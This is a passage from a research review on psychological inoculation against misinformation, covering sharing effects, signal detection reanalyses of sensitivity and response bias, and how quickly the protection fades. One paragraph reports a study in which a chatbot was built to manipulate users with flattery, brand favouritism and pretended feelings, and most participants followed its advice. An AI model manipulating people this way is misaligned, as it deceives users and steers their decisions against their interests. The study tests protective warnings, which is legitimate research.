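The results for sharing are less encouraging. The checklist cut the odds of sharing misinformation by 56 per cent, with a confidence interval from 15 to 77 per cent. For legitimate posts the interval ran from 32 to 61 per cent, which lies entirely inside the other one. People shared less of everything, and the data do not show that they became choosier. (Participants shared misinformation only 1.9 per cent of the time, so the estimate is imprecise.)

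In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial in four experiments with 3,832 people in total. Participants scrolled through a feed, watched either this video or a neutral one partway through, and then kept scrolling. The researchers recorded likes, shares and time spent on each post to see whether the video changed how people treated emotional posts compared with other posts.

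In two experiments, the feed consisted of real tweets, and the video had essentially no effect. In another, the feed consisted of made-up posts from the earlier laboratory studies, covering all five manipulation techniques, and the video again did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. Sharing fell only in the last experiment, where emotional manipulation was the only technique in the feed. The effect size was d = 0.16, close to the 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had found for the same video. The scrolling feed by itself therefore did little to weaken the effect, which disappeared when the feed also included other kinds of manipulation.

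Wang and colleagues see this as a problem of transfer, the difficulty of applying a lesson in a new setting without a reminder. A feed with only one kind of manipulative post resembles a test on the video and may also reinforce the lesson. In a mixed feed, people have to remember the lesson and notice for themselves where it applies.

The experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence for this than the one with mixed made-up posts. A language model had selected the tweets for positive or negative sentiment, but a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative, so viewers could apply the lesson correctly and still like and share sincere emotional tweets. The typical participant in those two experiments also shared nothing, which left little sharing to reduce. Neither objection applies to the mixed made-up posts, which included clear examples of the technique. However, Wang and colleagues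 did not measure recognition or belief, so we can't tell from their data whether people failed to notice the manipulation or noticed it and shared the post anyway.

Several differences could explain why the two projects disagree. McPhedran and colleagues showed one post per screen, and people had to press a button to see the next. Wang and colleagues argue that showing a single post makes it obvious that people should apply what they have just learned to it. The checklist was also broader than a lesson on emotional language, and it suited posts such as doctored images and cryptocurrency scams. Finally, McPhedran and colleagues mainly counted engagement with misinformation, which falls if people become more cautious about everything, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only a change in the difference between emotional posts and others.

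Van der Linden and colleagues object that simulated feeds don't represent what people do on a real platform. They are right, but most of the differences between Wang's experiments and a real platform favoured the video. Participants could not skip it, it played with the sound on in three of the four experiments, and they returned to the feed immediately afterwards. A video that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better as an advertisement.

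Data from real accounts have not settled the question. In the first of the Twitter trials by Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, about 0.47 per cent of tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both the treated and control groups, but so few users saw the video that this result means little. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues report a more positive result from survey experiments in the UK and US, but they measured what people said they would do.

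### Behaviour can change without recognition

The steps of the chain don't always occur in order. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested inoculation against messages from dubious experts. It made people less likely to choose news from unreliable sources, but it did not neutralise the misinformation itself. Avoiding these sources still offers some protection because it reduces people's exposure to misleading articles.

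Skill at recognising manipulation is also a poor predictor of behaviour. *Misleading But Not Fake* introduces a test of how well people distinguish misleading from neutral content. The test was developed in four studies, the largest with 19,773 people. High scorers were much better at telling manipulative statements from neutral ones, but they did not necessarily make better decisions about what to share or reply to.

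The same gap appears in conversations with AI. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without any intervention, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent, but did not make people better at flagging the manipulative messages. Across the whole experiment, participants flagged flattery 4 per cent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 per cent of the time. They flagged the chatbot's pretence of human feelings or experience more than three times as often, but still followed 73.3 per cent of the advice. These figures are rough, with about 30 people per group, but a trial that measured only recognition would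 have missed the benefit of the warnings.

### Is recognition worth having in itself?

Researchers who develop inoculation treatments reply that a test of true against false headlines sets the wrong standard. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) point out that misleading content is more common than outright falsehood and often contains some truth. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. It implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, though the facts showed only that the death followed the vaccination. They cite an estimate that such headlines reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers.

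This is a good argument against measuring only truth discernment. A reader who learned to distrust the *Tribune* headline would not score higher on a true-or-false test and might score lower, because the doctor did die. The null result from Pennycook and colleagues therefore doesn't show that technique recognition is useless.

A reader can recognise the fallacy in the headline and still conclude that the vaccine is dangerous, which is the belief that did the harm. A video about emotional language would give viewers little reason to doubt the headline, because the headline contains no outrage or dramatic wording. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that emotional content need not be fallacious, and they call identifying a technique only a first step towards resistance. They also describe a strong correspondence in laboratory studies between identifying a technique and trusting the content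 less. Across the five videos, larger effects on identification do tend to come with larger effects on trust, but the effect on trust is less than half the size.

Recognizing manipulation may also be worthwhile even if it doesn't change what people believe or share. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that inoculation lets people judge a claim while aware that someone is trying to manipulate their feelings. A person who notices the attempt and still accepts the claim has arguably made a freer choice than one who never noticed. Teaching this awareness is a reasonable educational aim, but it isn't enough for a campaign that promises resistance to misinformation.

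To test that promise on misleading content, researchers need to ask people about the conclusion the content suggests, such as whether the vaccine causes deaths. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* comes closer to this than a recognition test. It measured how much people relied on misinformation in their reasoning and included behavioural measures, such as how much they would pay for a product. Prebunking reduced this reliance, but corrections given after the misinformation generally worked better.

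## Do inoculated people judge better, or only doubt more?

The checklist that made people share less misinformation in a mock social media feed also made them share fewer legitimate posts. In many inoculation studies, people who flag more misleading posts after a treatment may have learned to tell them from sound ones, or they may have become more willing to call any post misleading. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a test that contains only manipulative headlines, as the tests in the YouTube and Instagram trials did. They need to include sound items as well and analyse both together, usually with signal detection theory. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to wartime studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static.

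### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose people read a mix of misleading and sound posts and flag those they think are misleading. The hit rate, H, is the share of misleading posts they flag. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound posts they flag.

The theory assumes that every post gives a stronger or weaker impression of being misleading, and that a person flags it if the impression passes a threshold. The impressions form two equally wide bell curves, one for misleading posts and one for sound ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, and response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

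d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. People who guess have a d′ of 0, because they flag both kinds of post equally often. People with a positive c are reluctant to flag any post, and people with a negative c are quick to flag posts.

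If a control group flags 60 per cent of misleading posts and 30 per cent of sound ones, z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. Here is that group beside three imaginary treated groups:

| Group | Misleading posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Treated, only more suspicious | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | −0.14 |
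| Treated, better at judging | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Treated, better but very suspicious | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Two of the treatments raise the hit rate from 60 to 70 per cent, but one of them does so only by making people flag more posts of every kind. The two would score equally well on a test with only misleading posts.

The last row shows why the simple gap between the two rates can mislead. Its gap is the same as the controls', although sensitivity is about a third higher. Conversely, if the controls became more suspicious with no change in sensitivity, and flagged 90 per cent of misleading posts, they would also flag 69 per cent of sound ones. The gap would shrink to 21 points, making them look worse at judging. Discernment scores based on average ratings have a similar weakness.

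Most studies ask people to rate items on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can then treat each point on the scale as a threshold, calculate both rates at each one, and plot the rates against each other to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. It is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen sound item as more reliable than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting half. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 0.78 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71, and a d′ of 1.05 to an AUC of 0.77.

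### The first reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied ROC analysis to data from five published papers. Four were about *Bad News*, and the fifth was about *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game on Covid-19 misinformation. Participants had rated true and false news items before and after playing. The original researchers had compared average ratings, and in two of the papers they left the true items out of the main analysis or did not report them.

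The results for the people who played the games are below. The bias index runs from −1, for someone who accepts everything as true, to +1, for someone who rejects everything. (In the worked example, the treatment that only adds suspicion moves it from −0.22 to +0.22.)

| Study | Players | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
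| *Bad News*, against Tetris | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, headline set A | part of 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, headline set B | part of 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, first long-term experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, second long-term experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
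| *Go Viral!*, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Players became more suspicious in every study, and significantly so in all but one. AUC rose significantly in only three, and there are reasons to discount each of those. In the largest study, the false headlines were invented but the true ones came from major news events. Many participants must have known that these were true, so extra doubt could lower only their ratings of the invented headlines, which looks like better judgement. In the first *Go Viral!* study, the rise was tiny (d = 0.06). In the second, AUC also rose among people who had played Tetris, from 0.84 to 0.86.

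Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games don't improve sensitivity when the true and false items are comparable. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the games add doubt. Several of the groups had fewer than 100 players, too few to detect a small gain, and AUC rose in seven of the eight groups. The average rise was 0.02, compared with 0.002 in the five control groups. A rise of 0.02 would be about a third of the improvement in the worked example, and it might well be significant in a larger analysis.

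### A replication by students

Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the *Bad News* experiment with more true items. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), 353 people rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. As in the original study, *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets (d = 0.58), but it lowered belief in true ones almost as much (d = 0.51). Players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones (AUC) did not change, and the data were about eight times more probable if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one. Players lost more belief in tweets they had first rated as true than in tweets they had been unsure about.

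This is good evidence that the game can damage belief in accurate information, but weaker evidence that the damage is as large as the benefit. The researchers calculated that even if the game had lowered belief only in the false tweets, the experiment would have had about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the game's effects on true and false tweets. Three quarters of the tweets were false, so participants who noticed this had reason to become more suspicious. Even the Tetris players became slightly more suspicious. Graham and colleagues also could not tell whether people believed the tweets less or had only begun to use the rating scale more strictly.

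A 2024 survey experiment tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation, although Stafford counts it as further independent evidence that inoculation adds only doubt. About 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw one of these kinds of message or none of them. In the United States, five of the six messages lowered belief in false claims and four lowered belief in true ones, but these effects had disappeared a week later. The researchers compared average ratings and did not separate sensitivity from bias. The experiment shows that warnings about misinformation can make people doubt true claims, which is relevant to any forewarning, but a media literacy tip lacks the refuted example that defines inoculation.

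### The reply from the developers of inoculation

A much larger reanalysis by the developers of inoculation, including Lewandowsky and van der Linden, reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori et al., 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the average effect together, so even a small experiment that is inconclusive alone can add information. Both games and videos improved sensitivity without increasing response bias.

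If d′ rises while c stays the same, inoculated people must be flagging more misleading items and fewer sound ones, so they would trust sound information more than before. In the worked example, raising d′ from the controls' level to 1.05 with c still at 0.14 would mean flagging 65 per cent of misleading posts and 25 per cent of sound ones.

A gain in sensitivity is compatible with the earlier reanalysis, which found small rises that were mostly not significant. The finding on response bias is harder to reconcile with it. The difference may be partly because people tend to rate items more strictly the second time they see them, so studies without a control group exaggerate how much doubt a game adds. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Bad News* also added doubt in the Canadian experiment, which had a control group. The videos may cause less general suspicion than the original game.

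Stafford finds the new analysis persuasive, and notes that the researchers registered their plan in advance and published their data and code. The remaining worry is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their misleading items all had unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. Another experiment with the same kind of item would not reveal the problem. Stafford does not claim to know of such a flaw.

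In the group's laboratory tests of its five videos, each manipulative post had a neutral twin, and this choice of items could produce such a flaw. Suppose a video leads people to flag ten more of every 100 emotional posts and changes nothing else. In a test with neutral twins, only the manipulative posts are emotional, so the share flagged rises from 60 to 70 per cent for those posts and stays at 30 per cent for the twins. This raises d′ from 0.78 to 1.05, which counts as better judgement. If the same people instead judge true and false headlines that are all emotional, the share flagged rises from 60 to 70 per cent for false headlines and from 30 to 40 per cent for true ones. In that test d′ stays at 0.78, and the video appears only to have made people more suspicious.

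Signal detection theory measures sensitivity only to the distinction that researchers built into their test items. If the items contrast manipulative with neutral wording, a higher d′ means that people have learned to notice manipulative wording. The new analysis is good evidence that inoculation teaches this skill without making people distrust everything in the test. But the skill may not make them better at telling true news from false. The emotional-language video didn't improve that ability unless researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt.

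The objection about a single research group also applies to the critics' first paper, because the five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed came from that group. New experiments by other researchers are more useful here than a third analysis of the same data.

### Evidence from outside the group

In a *Bad News* experiment by other researchers with 1,002 Indian adults, the game improved sensitivity with a d of 0.45, far more than in most other tests of it. But participants saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set was easier, their scores would have risen even if they had learned nothing.

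Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and a plan registered in advance, and swapped the order of the two headline sets for about half of them. Neither AUC (0.73 before the game, 0.72 after) nor response bias changed significantly. Easier headlines don't fully explain the original gain, because even the participants who saw the sets in the original order failed to improve. The new study had no control group, and each person rated only two true headlines before the game and two after it. Its sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but not one of 0.10. The researchers were independent of the game's developers, but two of the three had also written the first critical reanalysis.

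Seabrooke and colleagues also discuss a Swedish classroom study in which AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after 516 students played *Bad News*. They regard the effect as negligible because its reported size is d = 0.06. That figure looks too low, since a smaller rise in AUC gave a d of 0.17 in the largest study of the first reanalysis. The Swedish study had no control group, so practice could explain some of the gain, but the gain is not obviously trivial.

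*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a broader analysis independent of the developers, supports the critics. It combined the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments and compared several treatments. Inoculation made people more likely to judge items false but did not improve their sensitivity. Paying people for correct answers improved sensitivity without making them more doubtful, which suggests that some errors come from a lack of effort.

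Few of the 30,530 people in this analysis had received an inoculation. According to the supplement, there were 729 in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended analysis, plus 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback. To turn ratings into yes-or-no answers, the researchers treated answers at the exact midpoint of a scale as missing, and they lost 27.68 per cent of participants by excluding people with missing values. Someone whom a treatment had moved from "probably true" to "unsure" could therefore have dropped out of the data. The result is a reason for caution about inoculation, but it can't outweigh the analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which is comparable in total size but has much more data on inoculation itself.

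Conventional meta-analyses, which combine average ratings, give more favourable results. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (d = −0.36) and real information as more credible (d = 0.20), and they were better at discerning between the two (d = 0.20). If inoculation only added doubt, they should have rated real information as less credible too.

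However, the rise in trust came from issue-based treatments, where the effect was 0.40. These often tell people what is true as well as what is false, so they can raise belief in accurate statements directly. For technique-based treatments, the effect on trust in real information was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.17. On average, these treatments left trust in sound information about the same. That is better than critics feared, but it is not evidence of the gain in trust that an unchanged c would imply.

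Publication bias is a further problem, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. After one standard correction for it, the effect on misinformation shrank from −0.36 to −0.14 and was no longer significant. The estimate for discernment barely changed, but it is based on 12 studies from five papers, most of them by van der Linden's group. The researchers found no significant difference between that group's results and other people's on three outcomes, but discernment was not one of them.

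Another meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, has more participants (85,373 across 40 studies) but can't help settle the dispute. It finds that prebunking made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35) and made people less willing to share it (d = 0.23). Both results concern only misleading content, so greater suspicion of all content would produce them just as easily as better judgement.

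*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested the distinction more directly, because its statements were true or false and also argued either for or against acting on climate change. An inoculation about accuracy helped people identify false statements that argued for delay (δ = 0.11, a standardised difference like d). It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements that argued for delay, so they had not simply learned to reject one side. The effect is very small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but a successful treatment should produce this pattern.

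In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe a separate signal detection meta-analysis of misinformation interventions in general, which was unfinished in June 2025. They concluded at the time that it was still unclear whether such interventions make people more discriminating or just more sceptical. For inoculation, the evidence has since shifted towards a small improvement in how well people discriminate between the kinds of items its developers use. The original *Bad News* game is still the treatment with the most evidence that it makes people more sceptical.

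### What extra doubt costs

The effect of added suspicion depends on how much of what people read is misleading. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are misleading and 950 are sound. The controls in the worked example would flag 30 misleading posts and 285 sound ones. The treatment that only adds suspicion would raise these numbers to 35 and 380, so people would catch five more misleading posts and wrongly reject 95 more sound ones. If half the posts were misleading, people given the same treatment would catch 50 more misleading posts per 1,000 and wrongly reject 50 more sound ones.

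Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people encounter far more true news than false, so they expect a treatment that adds general doubt to do more harm than good if it reaches a large population. Readers already lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay collected 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of these results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 they made more errors on true news than on false.

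The two kinds of error needn't be equally harmful. Rejecting a sound post about a football transfer costs nothing, while believing a fraudulent medical claim can be disastrous, and someone who faces many scams may be right to lower the threshold for suspicion. The reverse also happens, as when people refuse a safe vaccine because they distrust accurate reports about it. (Warnings that reduce trust in everything a chatbot writes involve the same trade-off.)

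Inoculation may also make people doubt some claims more than others. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity and the general threshold from a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that don't. If a treatment made people suspicious only of their political opponents, an average over all items would show a mild rise in general suspicion and hide the partisan pattern. To detect it, researchers would have to calculate the threshold separately for claims that fit participants' views and claims that don't.

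Developers have tried to reduce the side effect by adding exercises with feedback after the game, so that players also learn when they have been too sceptical. In one experiment with 2,558 people, which Seabrooke and colleagues include in their overview, *Bad News* increased suspicion by d = 0.35 on its own but by only 0.16 with feedback. Sensitivity rose significantly only with feedback, by just 0.06. In a later experiment with 882 people, sensitivity rose by 0.19 while suspicion fell slightly, but that experiment had no control group.

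## How fast does the protection fade?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of the treatment. In ordinary life, someone may see a misleading post weeks after watching a prebunking video. The best evidence on how much protection remains by then comes from five experiments by Maertens and colleagues, which used the climate text, the *Bad News* game and the emotional-language video. In total, 11,759 people in the United States completed the experiments, with follow-ups of up to a month.

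### Measurements over a month

In the text experiment, 1,825 people either read the inoculation text or did a word-sorting task. They then read the misleading petition about climate science either the same day or about 8 or 29 days later, and estimated what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. Each person took this final test only once. In the game experiment, 674 people rated the reliability of misleading posts at similar intervals.

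The last and most informative video experiment had 2,220 participants, who judged how manipulative various posts were. All of them took the test right after a 30-second video and again about 29 days later. Some people in each experiment also received a booster after 8 or 9 days. These are the effects compared with control groups (Cohen's d):

| Treatment | Same day | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
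|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (n.s.) | n.s. | n.s. |
| Short video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

After a month, the text's effect is small in standardised terms but still about 5 points on the 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range from 1 to 10. That is roughly enough to offset the 4.8-point drop the petition caused in people without a defence. As on the first day, part of the effect may be direct persuasion, because the treatment page also included a message about the scientific consensus.

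### The shape of the curve

Maertens and colleagues compare the fading to an exponential forgetting curve, by which they mean that most of the loss comes early. Strictly, an exponential curve loses the same share of its height in every equal stretch of time, so it has a constant half-life. If an effect falls from d₁ to d₂ in t days, the half-life is

t × ln 2 / ln(d₁/d₂).

The text's effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in the first 8 days, a half-life of about 8 days. Over the next 21 days it fell from 0.384 to 0.281, a half-life of about 47 days. A single exponential curve cannot pass through all three estimates. If the effect had kept halving every 8 days, only 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, a quarter of what the researchers measured. People may forget the details of a text within days and remember its main message for much longer, but three measurements aren't enough to test that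 explanation.

The estimates are also noisy. The drop from 0.38 to 0.28 is smaller than its standard error, so the effect may have stopped fading after the first week. An exponential curve that starts at 0.68 and halves every 17 days would miss all three estimates but stay within their confidence intervals. The data therefore favour a curve that flattens out, but they don't rule out exponential decay.

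The timing of follow-ups therefore matters. A team that tested people on the first day and after 8 days would have predicted almost no effect after a month, while one that tested only after 8 and 29 days and assumed a constant half-life would have estimated the initial effect at 0.43 instead of 0.74. To find the shape of the curve, researchers need several measurements in the first two weeks, when the effect changes fastest, and at least one much later to see whether it levels off.

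Later measurements also need many more people. Detecting an effect of 0.74 with 90 per cent probability takes about 40 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.28 takes about 270. In the text experiment, 48 per cent of people had dropped out by the last follow-up, so researchers would have to recruit more than 500 per group to end up with 270. Showing that the effect had really shrunk between day 8 and day 29 would take about 4,000 people in each of four groups.

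### Does a game wear off faster than a text?

Maertens and colleagues conclude that the game's effect appears to fade faster than the text's. The text still had a significant effect after 29 days, while the game's effect was no longer significant after 9 days (p = 0.061). But significance depends on sample size, and the game experiment ended with an average of 135 people per group, compared with 260 for the text. The confidence interval for the game's effect after 9 days runs from −0.01 to 0.50, which includes both zero and 0.38, the text's effect at about the same time.

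Protection from the text and from *Bad News* could plausibly fade at different rates, because the petition makes the exact claim that the text prepares people for, while *Bad News* players have to remember six techniques. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a text's effect wore off faster than a game's when both taught techniques, which suggests that content matters more than format.

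A later game experiment was better designed to trace the curve. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested each player of *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, once, on a random day within a month. The average effect was 0.76 in the first ten days and about 0.3 in each of the next two ten-day periods, when it was no longer significant. These results would fit almost any curve, including the same steep drop followed by a plateau, because the reported statistics imply that the comparison for the first ten days involved only 46 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.47.

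### When the test is itself a booster

Researchers can also slow the fading by accident, simply by measuring it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, asked people to rate 18 misleading headlines before and after they played *Bad News* or Tetris. In one experiment, 118 people rated headlines three more times over three months. In another, 110 people rated them only once more, after two months. These are the mean reliability ratings:

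| | Before | Right after | Follow-up | Follow-up | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests, *Bad News* | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| Regular tests, Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| One late test, *Bad News* | 3.14 | 2.64 | – | – | 2.90 |
| One late test, Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | – | – | 3.32 |

With regular tests, *Bad News* players lowered their ratings by 0.53 more than Tetris players right after the game, and the difference was still 0.53 three months later. Without regular tests, the difference shrank from 0.43 to 0.15 in two months, so about a third of it remained.

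The doubt that *Bad News* casts on true headlines seems to fade as well. In the experiment with regular tests, players' ratings of true headlines fell by 0.43 more than the controls' right after the game, but only 0.15 more after three months. In the other experiment, this side effect had disappeared after two months. The researchers used only three true headlines in each experiment and consider the measure unreliable, so the evidence is weak.

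Rating headlines may preserve the effect because it makes people recall the lesson and apply it, or people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A third experiment in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* tested the second explanation by using new headlines at the follow-up, and the effect persisted. The comparison between the first two experiments is still loose, because they recruited different people and participants were not randomly assigned to take the extra tests.

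Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested whether an immediate test helps the protection last. Some participants judged social media posts right after an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others judged them only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than controls at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had not were no better than controls (d = 0.01). A second experiment found much the same with a game, and showed that the immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lesson. Watching unrelated videos alongside the inoculation did not measurably weaken the protection, so lack of practice seems to matter more than competition from other content.

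Maertens and colleagues report in one place that the video can work for a month and in another that its effect lost significance within two weeks. An immediate test probably explains this difference too. In the month-long experiment, everyone judged ten posts right after the video. In the first video experiment, separate groups took the test on the first day and two weeks later, so the later group had not practised on an earlier test. The researchers count the immediate test among the boosters that worked.

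The video's 78 per cent retention (0.23 out of 0.30) therefore applies to people who watched and then practised. The two effects also come from different samples, the initial one from 5,703 people and the later one from the 2,220 who completed every stage. People who see the video as an advertisement get no practice, so the zero effect after 48 hours is a better guide for them. That zero effect also makes it even less likely that learning explains the Instagram result, where the gap had not shrunk after five months.

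A treatment can also include practice that is easy to overlook. *Bad Vaxx* ended with a feedback exercise. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested such exercises in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, partly as a remedy for rapid fading. The *Bad Vaxx* players also had to write a message warning others about misleading information. Their results may not apply to people who only play the game.

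*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* describes *Bad News* as having detectable effects for up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders or "booster shots". In the original experiment, the reminders were the researchers' own tests, a detail that later summaries can easily leave out.

Any study that measures the same people repeatedly runs this risk. Researchers can avoid it by testing a separate group at each date, as in the text experiment, or measure it by giving only a random half of the participants the immediate test. Both approaches require more people. Repeated testing can also affect controls. In the 2025 *Bad News* experiment, the controls took all three tests while each player took only one. If repeated rating makes people stricter, as the Tetris group's falling scores suggest it might, the comparison understated the game's remaining effect.

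The same problem can arise when measuring persuasion. If researchers ask people for their opinion right after a conversation with a chatbot and again a month later, they can't tell how much of the change would have lasted without the first question. People may stick to an answer they have already given. The size of the distortion may differ from that in inoculation experiments, because giving an opinion is not practice in a skill.

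### Memory or motivation?

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations for how long the effect lasts. In the motivation model, which is closest to McGuire's theory, people resist for as long as they feel threatened enough to want to defend their beliefs. In the memory model, they resist for as long as they remember what they learned. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, had proposed a third model that combines the two. In this model, motivated people learn the lesson better, and how well they remember it then determines how long the effect lasts.

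The researchers measured memory with 12 factual questions about the treatment, such as what the text was about. To measure motivation, they asked people how much they agreed with three statements, such as that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. They then estimated how much of the treatment's effect each factor explained. With the text, both memory and motivation contributed. With the game, only memory had a direct effect on people's ratings, while motivation was linked to better memory. With the video, the two together accounted for the whole effect. Memory was the strongest predictor across the experiments.

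The group averages are consistent with this. After 29 days, people who had read the text or played the game were no more motivated than controls, but they remembered much more of the material. The text still had an effect at that point, so extra motivation at the time of the test can't have sustained it.

The statistical models are less conclusive than they look because the researchers could not randomly assign people a good or bad memory. A participant who pays attention will remember more of the treatment and also judge posts more carefully. For the climate text, remembering the consensus message is almost the same as giving a high estimate of the consensus. However, the 12 questions were a fairly crude measure of memory, and measurement error usually makes a predictor look weaker than it is.

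Maertens and colleagues also see their results as evidence against the old idea that resistance grows for some days after the treatment, because the effects they found were largest immediately afterward. But the experiment doesn't test McGuire's expectation that a delay would help people against arguments they had not yet heard refuted, since the text had already prepared participants for the petition's claim.

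### What boosters add

Boosters are a better test of the models because the researchers assigned them at random. The text booster was the same text again. After 29 days, people who had read it twice showed an effect of 0.48 relative to controls, compared with 0.28 for people who had read it once. The difference between these two groups, 0.19, was not significant (p = 0.085). The booster improved memory of the text far more, by 0.74.

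The game booster was a five-minute version of *Bad News* in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. It improved memory by 0.54 compared with a single game, but after 29 days Maertens and colleagues found no significant differences in reliability ratings between the booster, single-game and control groups (p = 0.073). They still list it among the boosters that worked. A peer reviewer had objected to their treating non-significant trends in this experiment as mixed evidence, and they agreed to remove such statements.

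In the last video experiment, the researchers tried to separate memory from threat. Everyone in the table below had first seen the inoculation video, then watched a second video 9 days later:

| Second video | Discernment after 29 days, compared with controls (d) | Gain in memory over the neutral video (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | – |
| The inoculation video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Warning and emotional music, no explanation | 0.26 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
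| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Only the explanation made a clear difference, beating the neutral video by about 0.2, roughly three times the standard error. The resulting effect was larger than the 0.30 measured on the first day, so these viewers had probably learned something more as well as forgotten less.

The repeated video raised memory scores slightly more than the explanation did but barely improved discernment, which doesn't fit the memory model well. Either one of these results is due to chance, or the 12 questions measured the wrong kind of memory. One question was about which example the video had used, and someone can remember that without being any better at judging a new post.

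The warning video did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so its failure is weak evidence about the role of motivation. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the video could have worked, because it gave people nothing to think about.

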